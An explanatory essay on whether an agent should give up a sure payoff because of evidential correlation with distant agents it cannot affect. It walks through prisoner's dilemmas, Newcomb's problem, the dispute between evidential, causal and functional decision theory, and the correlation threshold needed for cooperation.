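# Whether to give up a payoff for agents one cannot causally affect, and whether the correlation between choices is strong enough to justify it

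## The choice between a sure payoff and agents out of reach

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. In a few of the choices it deals with, an act has no effect on some other agent but is evidence about what that agent will do. The question here is whether anyone should give up a sure gain for the sake of agents she can never affect, signal to or observe, because her doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same.

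*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a choice of this kind. One agent cares only about reducing involuntary suffering. Hardly any is left where she lives, so her next effort would produce just 1 unit of value by her own standards. With the same effort, she could set up a society whose members live happily, make interesting art and do science. She places no value on that, but it is worth 100 to agents in other parts of the universe who want such things. One of those agents loves art and lives where no signal from the first agent can reach her. She faces the reverse problem. Her world has plenty of art, but also wars, loneliness and blood sports, and she could relieve much of that misery with little loss of art. Neither agent will ever learn what the other chose.

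The art lover is a *distant agent*: one whom the decider can neither affect causally nor observe. Nothing the suffering reducer does will change the art lover's choices or experiences. It can change how much art the universe contains, and the art lover wants there to be more. (The figures 1 and 100 presuppose that one can compare utility between agents. Oesterheld admits that this is difficult and assumes it for the time being.)

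### The prisoner's dilemma

The choice has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. The usual story has two prisoners deciding whether to confess. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) does without the jail. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must either keep the cap or give it to the other, and both would rather have two caps than one. Suppose that the cap one already has is worth 1 and the other's cap is worth 3. The outcomes, with Bill's first, are:

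| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Bill keeps | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 4 by keeping and 3 by giving. If she keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping *strictly dominates* giving, meaning he does better by keeping whatever she does. Rose can reason the same way, so both keep their caps and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had given. Giving is usually called cooperating, and keeping is called defecting.

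The game is played only once. If there were many rounds, Bill could reward Rose for giving and punish her for keeping, and much of the literature on cooperation is about how that works. Distant agents have no second round and could not see the result of the first.

Bill may be unsure what Rose will do. His *credence* that she gives is his degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by his credence that it will come about. If Bill's credence that Rose gives is one half whatever he does, giving has an expected utility of 1.5 and keeping has 2.5. Any other credence leaves the same gap of 1, the value of the cap he would give away. So uncertainty alone gives Bill no reason to cooperate. But this calculation assumes that his credence about Rose is the same whether he supposes that he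 gives or that he keeps.

### Twenty players and a letter

The dilemma can also have many players. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) describes a game he ran by letter with twenty friends. He asked each friend for a single move, which would count against all nineteen others, and told them not to consult one another. Each player would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would receive $95.

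Oesterheld simplifies this to a *donation game*, a one-shot game in which each player may pay a cost to give the others a larger benefit. The game again has twenty players who cannot communicate, and each cares only about her own bank balance. Each player either cooperates, which adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, or defects, which adds $5 to her own.

| Others who cooperate | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
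|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $5 |
| 10 | $20 | $25 |
| 19 | $38 | $43 |

If *k* of the other nineteen players cooperate, cooperating pays 2*k* dollars and defecting pays 2*k* + 5. Defection therefore dominates, since it pays $5 more whatever the others do. Cooperating costs a player $5 but adds $38 in total to the others' payoffs. The best result for any one player is to defect alone, for $43, and the worst is to cooperate alone, for nothing. But if all twenty follow the dominance argument, they get $5 each instead of the $38 each they would have received by all cooperating.

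Several of Hofstadter's friends defected for this reason. One of them, Sidney Nagel, lay awake trying to justify cooperating but couldn't, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does." This is correct as a claim about causes.

### Exact copies

The table stays the same if the other nineteen players are exact copies of the first, deciding in exactly the same circumstances. No copy can influence another, and defecting still pays $5 more in every row. But if the copies decide deterministically, they all make the same decision, so most of the table, including the payoffs of $43 and $0, describes situations that will not occur. Either all twenty cooperate and the first player gets $38, or all twenty defect and she gets $5.

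Many people who would defect against strangers change their minds when the other players are their copies. Oesterheld, for example, finds the dominance argument much less attractive in this case and sees the choice as one between two whole worlds. Others would still defect, reasoning that they can't affect what the copies do and will get the extra $5 either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people remain committed to each view after decades of increasingly technical work.

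Anyone who switches to cooperating with perfect copies will find it hard to stop there. Oesterheld next imagines near-copies whose differences don't affect how they reason about the game. One has forgotten some childhood memory, one is better at basketball, and one received the instructions in a different font. Suppose the player is 99% confident that any given near-copy will choose as she does. If she cooperates, she should expect 19 × 0.99 × $2, or $37.62. If she defects, she should expect her own $5 plus 38 cents from the chance that some near-copies cooperate. The case for cooperating is hardly weaker than it was with perfect copies. It weakens gradually as the differences between the players grow, and there is no obvious point at which it stops holding.

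Hofstadter argued for cooperation differently. His players need to be alike only in being rational. If reasoning alone determines the answer, they will all reach the same one, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each player prefers the $57 from mutual cooperation to the $19 from mutual defection. He called such thinkers *superrational*. Oesterheld keeps the word but prefers to argue from similar ways of deciding. He thinks this argument is more rigorous, and it doesn't require an authority to vouch for everyone's rationality. He also concedes that real similarity will seldom be as strong as in the thought experiments. Even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he would not be nearly certain that the others would choose as he did.

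### What "correlation" means here

Since the similarity comes in degrees, the argument needs a measure of it. Let *C* stand for the following difference, where "I" is whoever is deciding:

*C* = P(the other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(the other cooperates | I defect)

The vertical bar means "given that", and both probabilities are the player's credences. For an exact copy, *C* is 1. If the other agent decides by tossing a fair coin, *C* is 0, because the player's choice gives her no evidence about how the coin fell. For the near-copies above, *C* is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If a player thinks that a stranger is 30% likely to cooperate given that she does and 28% likely given that she does not, *C* is 0.02. A negative value would mean that her cooperating is evidence that the other agent defects.

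*C* describes a particular decider's beliefs, given that decider's information, rather than a frequency in data. Suppose that two identical programs play the game a thousand times and cooperate every time. The record contains no correlation, because neither program ever varied. Yet a person who knows that the programs are identical, but not what they will do, should be certain that they will do the same thing. Oesterheld notes in a footnote that talk of correlated decisions makes sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief. Two people can therefore assign different values of *C* to the same distant agent without either being mistaken. A table of past choices may be good evidence about *C*, but the value cannot simply be read off it.

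*C* measures only the probabilistic dependence between choices, not causal influence. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three ways in which two propositions can be independent. They are logically independent if every combination of true and false is possible. They are probabilistically independent, relative to someone's credences, if supposing one does not change her credence in the other. They are causally independent if the truth of neither has any causal influence on the truth of the other. The choices of two deterministic copies are causally independent but logically and probabilistically dependent. The choices of two near-copies are both causally and logically independent, since they could differ, but they are still probabilistically dependent.

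Hofstadter uses long division as an illustration. A schoolgirl and a schoolboy in different counties both divide 507 by 13 and get 39, though neither influences the other. Suppose the girl first writes 49, then corrects her mistake. She changes her belief about what the boy had already written, without imagining that her correction changed his answer. Hofstadter thinks a player should see her own choice the same way, even when the others' replies are already in sealed envelopes in front of her.

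The dominance argument is open to attack because it compares options row by row, which is legitimate only if the rows are independent of the options. In the textbook's example, a student deciding whether to study notes that she will have more fun if she doesn't, whether or not she passes, and so might conclude that she shouldn't study. This is a mistake because studying affects her chance of passing. In the donation game with copies, the rows are causally independent of the player's choice but probabilistically dependent on it, and decision theorists disagree about which of the three kinds of independence matters.

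### Why a distant act can matter at all

In the donation game, a cooperator's $2 arrives in a bank account. When the art lover cooperates, the suffering reducer receives nothing herself, but some suffering ends in a place she will never hear from. That counts as a payoff for her only because she wants less suffering wherever it occurs. If she cared only about her own experiences or her own planet, the art lover's help would be worth nothing to her, and even a correlation of 1 between their choices would give her no reason to sacrifice anything.

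Oesterheld therefore lists caring about distant events among the preconditions for this kind of cooperation, and agents can do so to different degrees. An agent who gives distant events a hundredth of the weight of near ones values a distant gain of 100 units the same as a nearby gain of 1 unit. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charity and tend to prefer local causes when they do. He infers that most people are altruistic to some extent but care more about what is near.

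He adds that the agent must care about states of the world, and not only about her own acts or state of mind. People whose morality consists of rules for their own conduct usually meet this condition. Someone who refuses to lie, for example, usually also minds when other people lie, which is a preference about how the world goes. This matters because only 23.6% of philosophers in a survey he cites described themselves as consequentialists, people who judge acts by their results.

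The distant agent has to meet the same conditions. If the art lover cares only about art in her own region, the suffering reducer can't benefit her by making a sacrifice to build art elsewhere.

### The argument for sacrifice and the main objection

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) explains the central idea that an agent's cooperation gives it evidence that similar agents in disconnected regions are likely to cooperate too, which benefits them all. This idea is now usually called "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL), though Oesterheld called it "multiverse-wide superrationality". The argument for giving up the payoff has the following steps.

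1. There are distant agents who face a choice like the decider's, between a small gain for their own values and a larger one for the values of others.
2. By the decider's own credences, some of these agents are more likely to cooperate given that she cooperates than given that she defects. For them, *C* is above zero.
3. The decider cares about what happens where those agents are, and their cooperating would serve her values better than their defecting.
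4. The gain she should expect from their additional cooperation is greater than the payoff she gives up.
5. She should judge an act by how good a world she can expect given that she does it, including whatever the act indicates without causing.
6. Therefore she should give up the payoff.

Premise 5 holds under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, on which only an act's expected effects count. The main objection does not depend on that dispute and is to premises 2 and 4. Without a reliable model of the distant agents, the decider has no good reason to think that *C* is more than tiny, and perhaps no good reason to assign it any particular value. A return that depends on a number so small or so poorly known does not justify giving up a certain payoff.

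Oesterheld accepts the objection's premise. He expects correlations with real agents to be far weaker than those between near-copies, and relies on the number of agents to make up the difference. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, raises the related difficulty that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not. In that case, defecting would also be evidence of something the decider wants, namely that others with her values are pursuing them, so a positive *C* with the art lover would not settle what she should do.

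Anyone judging the case has to answer a series of questions in order, because a firm "no" to the first makes the rest irrelevant to this argument.

1. Is a correlation without any causal link a reason to act at all?
2. If it is, how large must *C* be with a single other agent before the sacrifice pays?
3. How can the decider estimate *C* without a reliable model of that agent, and do experiments bear the estimate out?
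4. What happens to *C* as she learns more about the others?
5. Could the others' ability to predict her give her a reason that similarity does not?
6. Do very many weak correlations add up to a strong reason?
7. Do the agents who correlate with her want different things from her, or mostly the same things?
8. What exactly should she give up, and for whose benefit?

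## Deciding whether correlation is a reason to act at all

Evidentialists and causalists agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. They disagree about which probabilities go into the sum. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, set the two formulas side by side. Let *K* be one way in which everything beyond the agent's causal influence might stand, including what distant agents do. Let *u*(*a*, *K*) be the utility of doing act *a* when *K* holds. Leaving aside uncertainty about the act's own effects, the formulas are:

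- Evidential decision theory (EDT): *V*(*a*) = Σ P(*K* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *K*)
- Causal decision theory (CDT): *U*(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) × *u*(*a*, *K*)

The sign Σ means "add up over every *K*". An evidentialist weights each *K* by her credence in it given that she does *a*. A causalist weights each *K* by her overall credence in it, which is the same for every act.

In one two-player donation game, cooperating gives the other player $20 and defecting adds $5 to one's own payoff. The other player is a near-copy who is 99% likely to make the same choice as the first player. Under evidential decision theory, the first player should cooperate, because cooperating is worth 0.99 × $20, or $19.80, and defecting is worth $5 plus 0.01 × $20, or $5.20. Under causal decision theory, she must use the same credence that the near-copy cooperates when she evaluates each option. If that credence is one half,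 cooperating is worth $10 and defecting $15. Defecting is worth $5 more at any other credence too, so she should defect.

Cooperating is worth 20*C* − 5 dollars more than defecting under EDT, where *C* is the correlation, and 5 dollars less than defecting under CDT, whatever the value of *C*.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the contrast in statisticians' causal notation. An evidentialist considers expected utility among the cases where she does *a*, while a causalist considers what expected utility would be if an outside intervention set her act to *a* and left everything causally prior to it unchanged. Both expectations are based on the agent's own model of the world. In statistics, treating the first quantity as the second is mistaking a correlation for an effect, and causalists accuse evidentialists of that mistake.

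### From Newcomb's problem to a double across the universe

The dispute grew out of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. Before going away, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

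Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth $11,000. Under CDT, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether or not the $1,000,000 is there. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% would take both boxes and 20% would take one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

*Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams 1975) showed that making the payoffs of a Newcomb problem symmetrical produces a prisoner's dilemma. In 1977 Lawrence Davis argued for cooperation on the grounds that two rational prisoners in the same situation will act in the same way, which philosophers now call the mirror principle. Hofstadter later made much the same argument.

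Two years later Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner." Each prisoner acts as the other's predictor, because her choice simulates his more or less well. Even a poor simulation can make cooperation the better act under EDT. With Newcomb's stakes, an average reliability just above 0.5005 is enough. But Lewis was a causalist and thought both prisoners should defect.

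Hofstadter took Davis's side in his 1983 column on superrationality. Leslie (1991) then applied the problem to agents who cannot signal each other. He imagined a double in the other half of the universe who, being a true double, throws a stone whenever he does. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the distant throw. He admitted that it isn't true causation but considered it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done." A causalist will agree that Leslie's throw guarantees the distant one but deny that it gives him any control over it.

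### Why the causalist defects

The case for CDT begins with the fact that one's own choice does not causally affect what the others do. Nozick illustrated this by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind but may not speak. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she hopes the agent will take both boxes. It seems perverse for an agent to do the opposite of what they know a better-informed friend would advise in every possible case.

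An evidentialist can reply that the friend is advising on a different decision. Anyone who could see into the box would learn nothing more about its contents from her own choice, so under EDT she would take both boxes too. The agent has to choose without seeing inside. This explains why the two verdicts differ, but it doesn't answer the causalist's complaint, since the agent knows in advance that she could do better by $1,000.

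The philosopher Arif Ahmed gives a sharper answer with a game in which the same complaint applies to the causalist. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) sets out the payoffs. The opaque box contains $100 or nothing, and the transparent one contains $1. After choosing, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor is right more than three-quarters of the time, so it is better to bet that she was right.

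A causalist takes both boxes for the extra dollar and then bets that the predictor was right. She ends up with $26 whether the prediction was right ($1 + $25) or wrong ($101 − $75). If she had taken one box and bet against the predictor, she would have had $75 in both cases, so she too could have done better whatever the predictor did. Neal replies that nobody could run this game without simulating the agent's thoughts in detail. An agent who might be the simulation has a causal reason to choose differently, because her choice may determine whether the box is filled.

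### Why others reject CDT

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave rich, and people who take both usually don't. One-boxers cite this as evidence against two-boxing. The causalist's best reply is that this compares the wrong groups, because evidentialists more often walk into a room with a million dollars in the box. As Isaacs and Levinstein put it on the causalist's behalf, among people who walk into a room with the million, those who take both boxes do better, and the same holds among people who walk into a room without it.

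Neal applies this reply to cooperation. He imagines a population of embezzlers, paired at random, who can each take an extra $1,000, but doing so stops a $1,000,000 payment to their partner. Whatever fraction of them cooperate, the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than the defectors. Cooperators do better only if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation and partners come from the same group. A cooperator is then more likely than a defector to belong to a cooperative group, and so to have a cooperative partner. Neal still recommends defecting, because nobody chooses which group they belong to.

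An evidentialist will answer that the embezzler doesn't know which group she is in, and that her own choice is some of the best evidence she has about that. Who does better depends on what one holds fixed when taking the average, which was the original question. Sjölander complains, with some reason, that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

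Ahmed's bets, from *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), put more pressure on CDT because no predictor is involved. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2 now, and suppose she is sure that the past determines her choices. Her payoffs are:

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

A causalist takes Bet 1 because it pays more whether P is true or false, and she can't causally affect the past. But if she takes it, P is false and she loses 1, whereas anyone who takes Bet 2 wins 1.

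James Joyce, a defender of CDT, has questioned whether an agent with such beliefs faces a real decision. Other causalists have proposed changes to the theory for deterministic cases. A natural change is to exclude combinations of choices that cannot occur, which here are the ones that pay 10 and −10. That might also lead a causalist to cooperate with an exact copy. It would not help with near-copies, where every combination can occur.

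Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes a seller who profits from buyers who follow causal decision theory. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and he believes her predictions are 75% accurate. He knows that at least one box contains money, so he must think at least one of them has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. That makes the box worth at least $1.50 by causal decision theory, so he buys it. But the box he buys contains money only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

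Now suppose that the day before the sale, after making her prediction, the seller offers to let him cancel for 20 cents. He treats his future purchase like any other event and expects it to lose 25 cents, so he pays. He has lost 20 cents for certain, though he could have kept it by refusing both offers.

The causalist's best defence against this certain loss is to judge whole plans at once. A buyer who does this compares "cancel the sale" with "buy the better-looking box", using the same credences for both, and never pays the 20 cents. He still buys a box and loses 25 cents on average. His only defence of that loss is the reply about rooms, that given what was in the boxes, buying one was a good idea.

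### Cooperating for causal reasons

If causes are what matter but universal defection looks wrong, one might try to derive cooperation from a causal theory, as Spohn (2007) tries to do in *Dependency Equilibria*. He agrees with Davis's conclusion but thinks the argument from the mirror principle is too quick. Two players who both defect also act alike, so the principle alone doesn't show that cooperating is rational.

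Spohn calls a joint probability distribution over two players' acts a *dependency equilibrium* if every act with positive probability maximises the player's expected utility, conditional on her doing it. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose also that each player cooperates with probability 0.5 and that, whichever act she chooses, the other player matches it with probability 0.75. Cooperating is then worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Since the two acts are equally good, this distribution is a dependency equilibrium. Another is for both players to cooperate with certainty, and no other dependency equilibrium is better for either player.

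Spohn admits that this looks like causal nonsense, because each player's act seems to depend on the other's. He answers that the dependence comes from a common cause. An agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her act, and something may have shaped both players' states of mind together. Each player is free to preserve that link by cooperating or to break it by defecting.

In Spohn's related treatment of Newcomb's problem, the agent has in effect decided before the prediction. Neal objects that people can reconsider and come to a quite different conclusion. Distant agents raise a further difficulty because they lack the kind of shared history that may well have shaped the states of mind of two players who grew up together. If their regions have never exchanged a signal, Spohn's common cause would have to lie in whatever those regions shared at the very beginning.

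### What functional decision theory changes

Functional decision theory (FDT) does not need a shared history. It keeps the causalist's formula but changes what counts as *K*. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent asks which output of her decision procedure would give the best results. She lets everything that depends on that output vary, wherever the procedure runs, and holds the rest fixed.

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both work out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who imagines one of them giving a different answer imagines the other giving it too. This would hold even if the calculators were on different sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. The example resembles Hofstadter's two schoolchildren. An agent who reasons this way about her psychological twin considers only the outcomes in which they both make the same choice. She compares $1,000,000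 each with $1,000 each and cooperates. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, since an accurate predictor has a model of her decision procedure.

FDT requires an agent to consider what would follow if its decision procedure had given a different output. But a procedure that outputs "cooperate" on a given input does so by logical necessity, so supposing that it had output "defect" means reasoning about something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

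The phrase "the same procedure" is harder to apply to distant agents. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, imagines two agents who both regard FDT as the ideal. Neither can carry it out perfectly, so each uses her own approximations, and the two end up running different procedures. Both choices depend on what the ideal theory recommends, but neither depends on the other, much as two people's estimates of a sum both depend on the true answer. When one agent asks what would follow if her own procedure had a different output, the other agent's choice stays fixed, so defecting dominates again.

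Kollin thinks the chance that the two agents use the same approximation is too low to support cooperation. A theory can be approximated in many ways, and a small difference is enough to prevent a match. Differences in payoffs or computing power make an exact match even less likely. Evidential reasoning can support cooperation despite such differences, provided that the agents and their situations are similar enough and no known fact screens off one choice from the other. Kollin therefore prefers a theory that keeps FDT's view of agents as procedures but uses conditional probabilities.

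Yudkowsky and Soares would resist this, since they write that an imperfect model weakens the dependence between prediction and act without eliminating it. A commenter on Kollin's essay adds that agents build these logical models for practical purposes, so no rule requires an agent to treat similar procedures as unconnected. But she would then need to decide how much the other agent's output changes with hers, and it's hard to see how she could do that without something close to a conditional probability. As it stands, FDT gives a clear reason to cooperate with exact copies but little guidance about the merely similar agents who would make up most of the population of a large universe.

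### Chewing gum and throat abscesses

The best-known objection to EDT comes from medicine. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, which Oesterheld discusses at length, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. A second study finds a gene, CGTA, that both makes people chew gum and makes them prone to abscesses. It reports these death rates:

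| | CGTA present | CGTA absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew | 99% | 11% |

(The two studies are slightly inconsistent, since no mixture of 89% and 8% can come to 90%, but this doesn't affect the example.) Chewing lowers the risk for people with the gene and for people without it, so anyone who wants to live should chew.

Naive EDT recommends the opposite. Suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene. The chance of death is then about 85% for a chewer and 15% for a non-chewer. An agent who puts these figures straight into the evidential formula will give up gum to avoid the bad news, which raises the agent's risk of dying.

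Evidentialists usually answer with the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving for gum. An agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she carries the gene, and whether she chews gives her no further evidence. Suppose the craving makes her 90% sure that she has the gene. Her chance of death is 80.9% if she chews and 90.2% if she doesn't, so under EDT she should chew.

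Oesterheld adds that the people in the study chewed because they felt like it, not because they had read the study and applied EDT to it. Someone who decides whether to chew by applying EDT to the study learns little about their genes from that decision, just as a wet lawn is no evidence of rain if you know that a sprinkler has been on.

Neal suspects that the tickle defence is too clever. Nearly everyone sees at once that the agent should chew, and he doubts that they reach that answer by thinking about tickles. They may simply be reasoning causally. He may well be right about how people reason, but an evidentialist only has to show that her theory gives the right answer.

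The defence might also undermine the case for cooperating with distant agents. Eells held that it applies to Newcomb's problem, and that an evidentialist should take both boxes. If an agent's inclination to cooperate screens off her choice in the same way, *C* drops to zero and the argument for sacrifice fails even under EDT. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that two players may share a way of deliberating as well as an inclination. An agent can know her beliefs, her desires and even her leanings halfway through deliberating without knowing what she will decide. She learns that only by deciding, so until then either decision would be evidence about her partner.

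### A common cause or shared reasoning

Oesterheld's second answer to the medical cases is that their correlations differ in kind from the correlation between copies. The gene is a common cause of chewing and abscesses. Two agents with the same decision algorithm are linked logically, because one cooperating implies that the other does. An agent can therefore ignore the gene's correlation with its choice and still take a copy's choice into account. Oesterheld points to several decision theories that do both, including Spohn's.

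The distinction between exact copies and a gene that causes an abscess is clear enough, because the gene does no reasoning. But Neal describes a case with features of both. Suppose everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer. Interviews find no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. The only explanation left is a lesion that causes cancer and also affects which decision rule people find convincing. People with the lesion tend to reason like causalists, so they smoke.

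If the lesion affects a person's decision rule, she has no craving to notice and learns which rule she follows only by deciding. The tickle defence fails here for the same reason Ahmed gave for its failure in the prisoner's dilemma. Under EDT, she apparently should not smoke, even though abstaining can't protect her from anything. Neal notes that this is awkward for Ahmed, who dismisses the idea that a lesion could affect a person's decision rule but relies on a shared mechanism of deliberation in his discussion of the prisoner's dilemma.

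So a correlation that works through agents' reasoning can still come from a common cause, and among people this must be normal. If two embezzlers are likely to decide alike, that may be because the same kind of schooling caused both decisions. Their correlation is partly like the one between copies and partly like the one the gene produces, and nobody has a rule for separating the parts.

Distant agents come closer to Oesterheld's clean case than neighbours do. If two species that have never been in contact arrive at the same argument for cooperating, shared schooling can't explain the agreement. The quality of the argument might explain it, just as the truths of arithmetic explain why distant calculators agree. Similar evolutionary pressures might also explain it, in which case the agents would have similar causes but not a common one.

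The distinction matters more to some theories than to others. FDT needs it to determine what the agent treats as variable. The evidential formula doesn't use it, and depends only on whether the choice is still evidence after the agent has taken account of everything she knows. An evidentialist can ignore the distinction, but she then has to accept the odd advice about Neal's lesion.

### Paying for better news

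Isaacs and Levinstein offer a newer case against EDT, designed so that no tickle defence could apply. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him on heads and torture him on tails. While he waits, a light flashes in each of two rounds. It matches the coin with 90% probability, green for heads and red for tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John knows that he will always make the same choice when he sees red. He sees red now and can't tell which round it is.

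If he is someone who doesn't pay, the red light makes torture 90% likely. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it, so red is weaker evidence of tails. In a version of the case with lights of varying brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when one doesn't know what time it is, the chance of torture given that he pays is about 86.7%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he minds torture enough. Yet paying lowers this probability only by adding false alarms. The coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

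This is a strong objection. It doesn't require an exotic predictor, and the question about riches now counts against the evidentialist, since those who pay lose the money and get nothing in return. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that the verdict would plausibly change if an act also had to look best once one has decided on it. They doubt this requirement for other reasons, such as that it sometimes rules out every option.

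This does not show that cooperating with similar agents is the same mistake. John's choice is evidence about a coin whose outcome doesn't depend on what people like him decide, whereas a cooperator's choice is evidence about other cooperators who, if they exist, do produce art or relieve suffering. Isaacs and Levinstein themselves say that one can take one box in Newcomb's problem without managing the news, as a follower of FDT does, and she would refuse to pay in John's cell. But someone who gives up EDT for FDT on these grounds faces Kollin's problem. She can cooperate with her exact copies, but she has to explain why agents who only resemble her should count.

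### Who can object that the correlation is weak

None of these arguments has settled whether correlation is a reason to act. Following CDT leads to poor choices in Ahmed's bets and loses money to Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, while following EDT leads to a poor choice in John's cell. A reader who is certain the causalist is right can stop here, but someone who gives EDT even a modest chance of being right may still have to consider what is at stake if EDT is correct.

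The strength of the correlation never matters to a strict causalist. In the donation game with a near-copy, cooperating costs her $5 whether *C* is 0.02, 0.98 or exactly 1, so she would defect even against a perfect double. The objection that the correlation with distant agents is too weak, or too poorly known, therefore makes sense only for people who already grant that correlation can be a reason to act.

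## Calculating how much correlation one other agent must have with you

Anyone who accepts evidential reasoning, even provisionally, can calculate how much correlation a sacrifice needs. In a donation game with only one other player, the calculation takes a few lines. Let *p* be the player's credence that the other cooperates given that she does, and *q* the same credence given that she defects, so that *C* = *p* − *q*. Under EDT, the two acts are worth:

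- Cooperating: *p* × benefit − cost
- Defecting: *q* × benefit

Cooperating is worth more if (*p* − *q*) × benefit is greater than the cost, which means that she should cooperate if

*C* > cost ÷ benefit

If she can give up $5 so that the other player gets $20, *C* must exceed 0.25 for it to be worthwhile. A near-copy with a *C* of 0.98 is well above this threshold, while a stranger with a *C* of 0.02 is below it. For Bill and Rose, whose caps are worth 1 to their owners and 3 to each other, *C* must exceed one third. Since *C* is never above 1, nobody has a reason to make a gift that takes more from them than it gives the other player, even if that player is an exact copy.

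Whether a player should cooperate depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, not on how likely the other player is to cooperate overall. Suppose a player in the $5 and $20 game thinks the other will certainly defect if she defects, and is 30% likely to cooperate if she cooperates. If she cooperates, she will probably get nothing back. But cooperating is worth 0.3 × $20, or $6, and defecting is worth $5, so she should cooperate. Now suppose a more trusting player puts the other's chance of cooperating at 99% if she cooperates and 90% if she defects. She is very likely to receive the $20 whatever she does, so cooperating is worth $19.80 to her and defecting $23, and she should defect.

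Lewis derived the same threshold in 1979 from how confident a prisoner is that her partner will match her choice. He averaged her credence in a match given that she cooperates (*p*) and given that she defects (1 − *q*), and called the result average estimated reliability, which equals (1 + *C*) ÷ 2. Under EDT, cooperation is the better act only if this exceeds (1 + *r*) ÷ 2, where *r* is the cost divided by the benefit, so the condition is again that *C* exceeds *r*. Newcomb's stakes require a reliability of 0.5005, which corresponds to a *C* of 0.001. Lewis notes that *r* is somewhat higher for someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before.

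Lewis adds in a footnote that below this threshold the two conceptions of rationality no longer conflict, and "on any conception, it is rational to rat." An evidentialist who finds that *C* is too small should therefore defect by the standards of her own theory.

### When the payoffs do not add

This threshold is so simple because cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does. In some prisoner's dilemmas it doesn't. Buhler, in *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, requires a "significant" credence that the two players' decisions depend on each other. One reader complained that a condition can't be both neat and as vague as that. Buhler's appendix supplies figures for two games, the first of which has the same payoffs as the exchange of caps:

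| Alice's payoff if | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| only Bob cooperates | 4 | 5 |
| only Alice cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| both defect | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, Alice gains 1 by defecting whether or not Bob cooperates. In the second, she gains 2 by defecting if he cooperates but only 1 if he defects. The more likely Bob is to cooperate in the second game, the more Alice gives up by cooperating herself, so she needs to know *p* and *q* separately.

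In the second game, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*. Suppose *C* is 0.4. If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1, so Alice should cooperate. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 3, so she should defect. In the first game, cooperating is better by 0.2 with either pair of credences.

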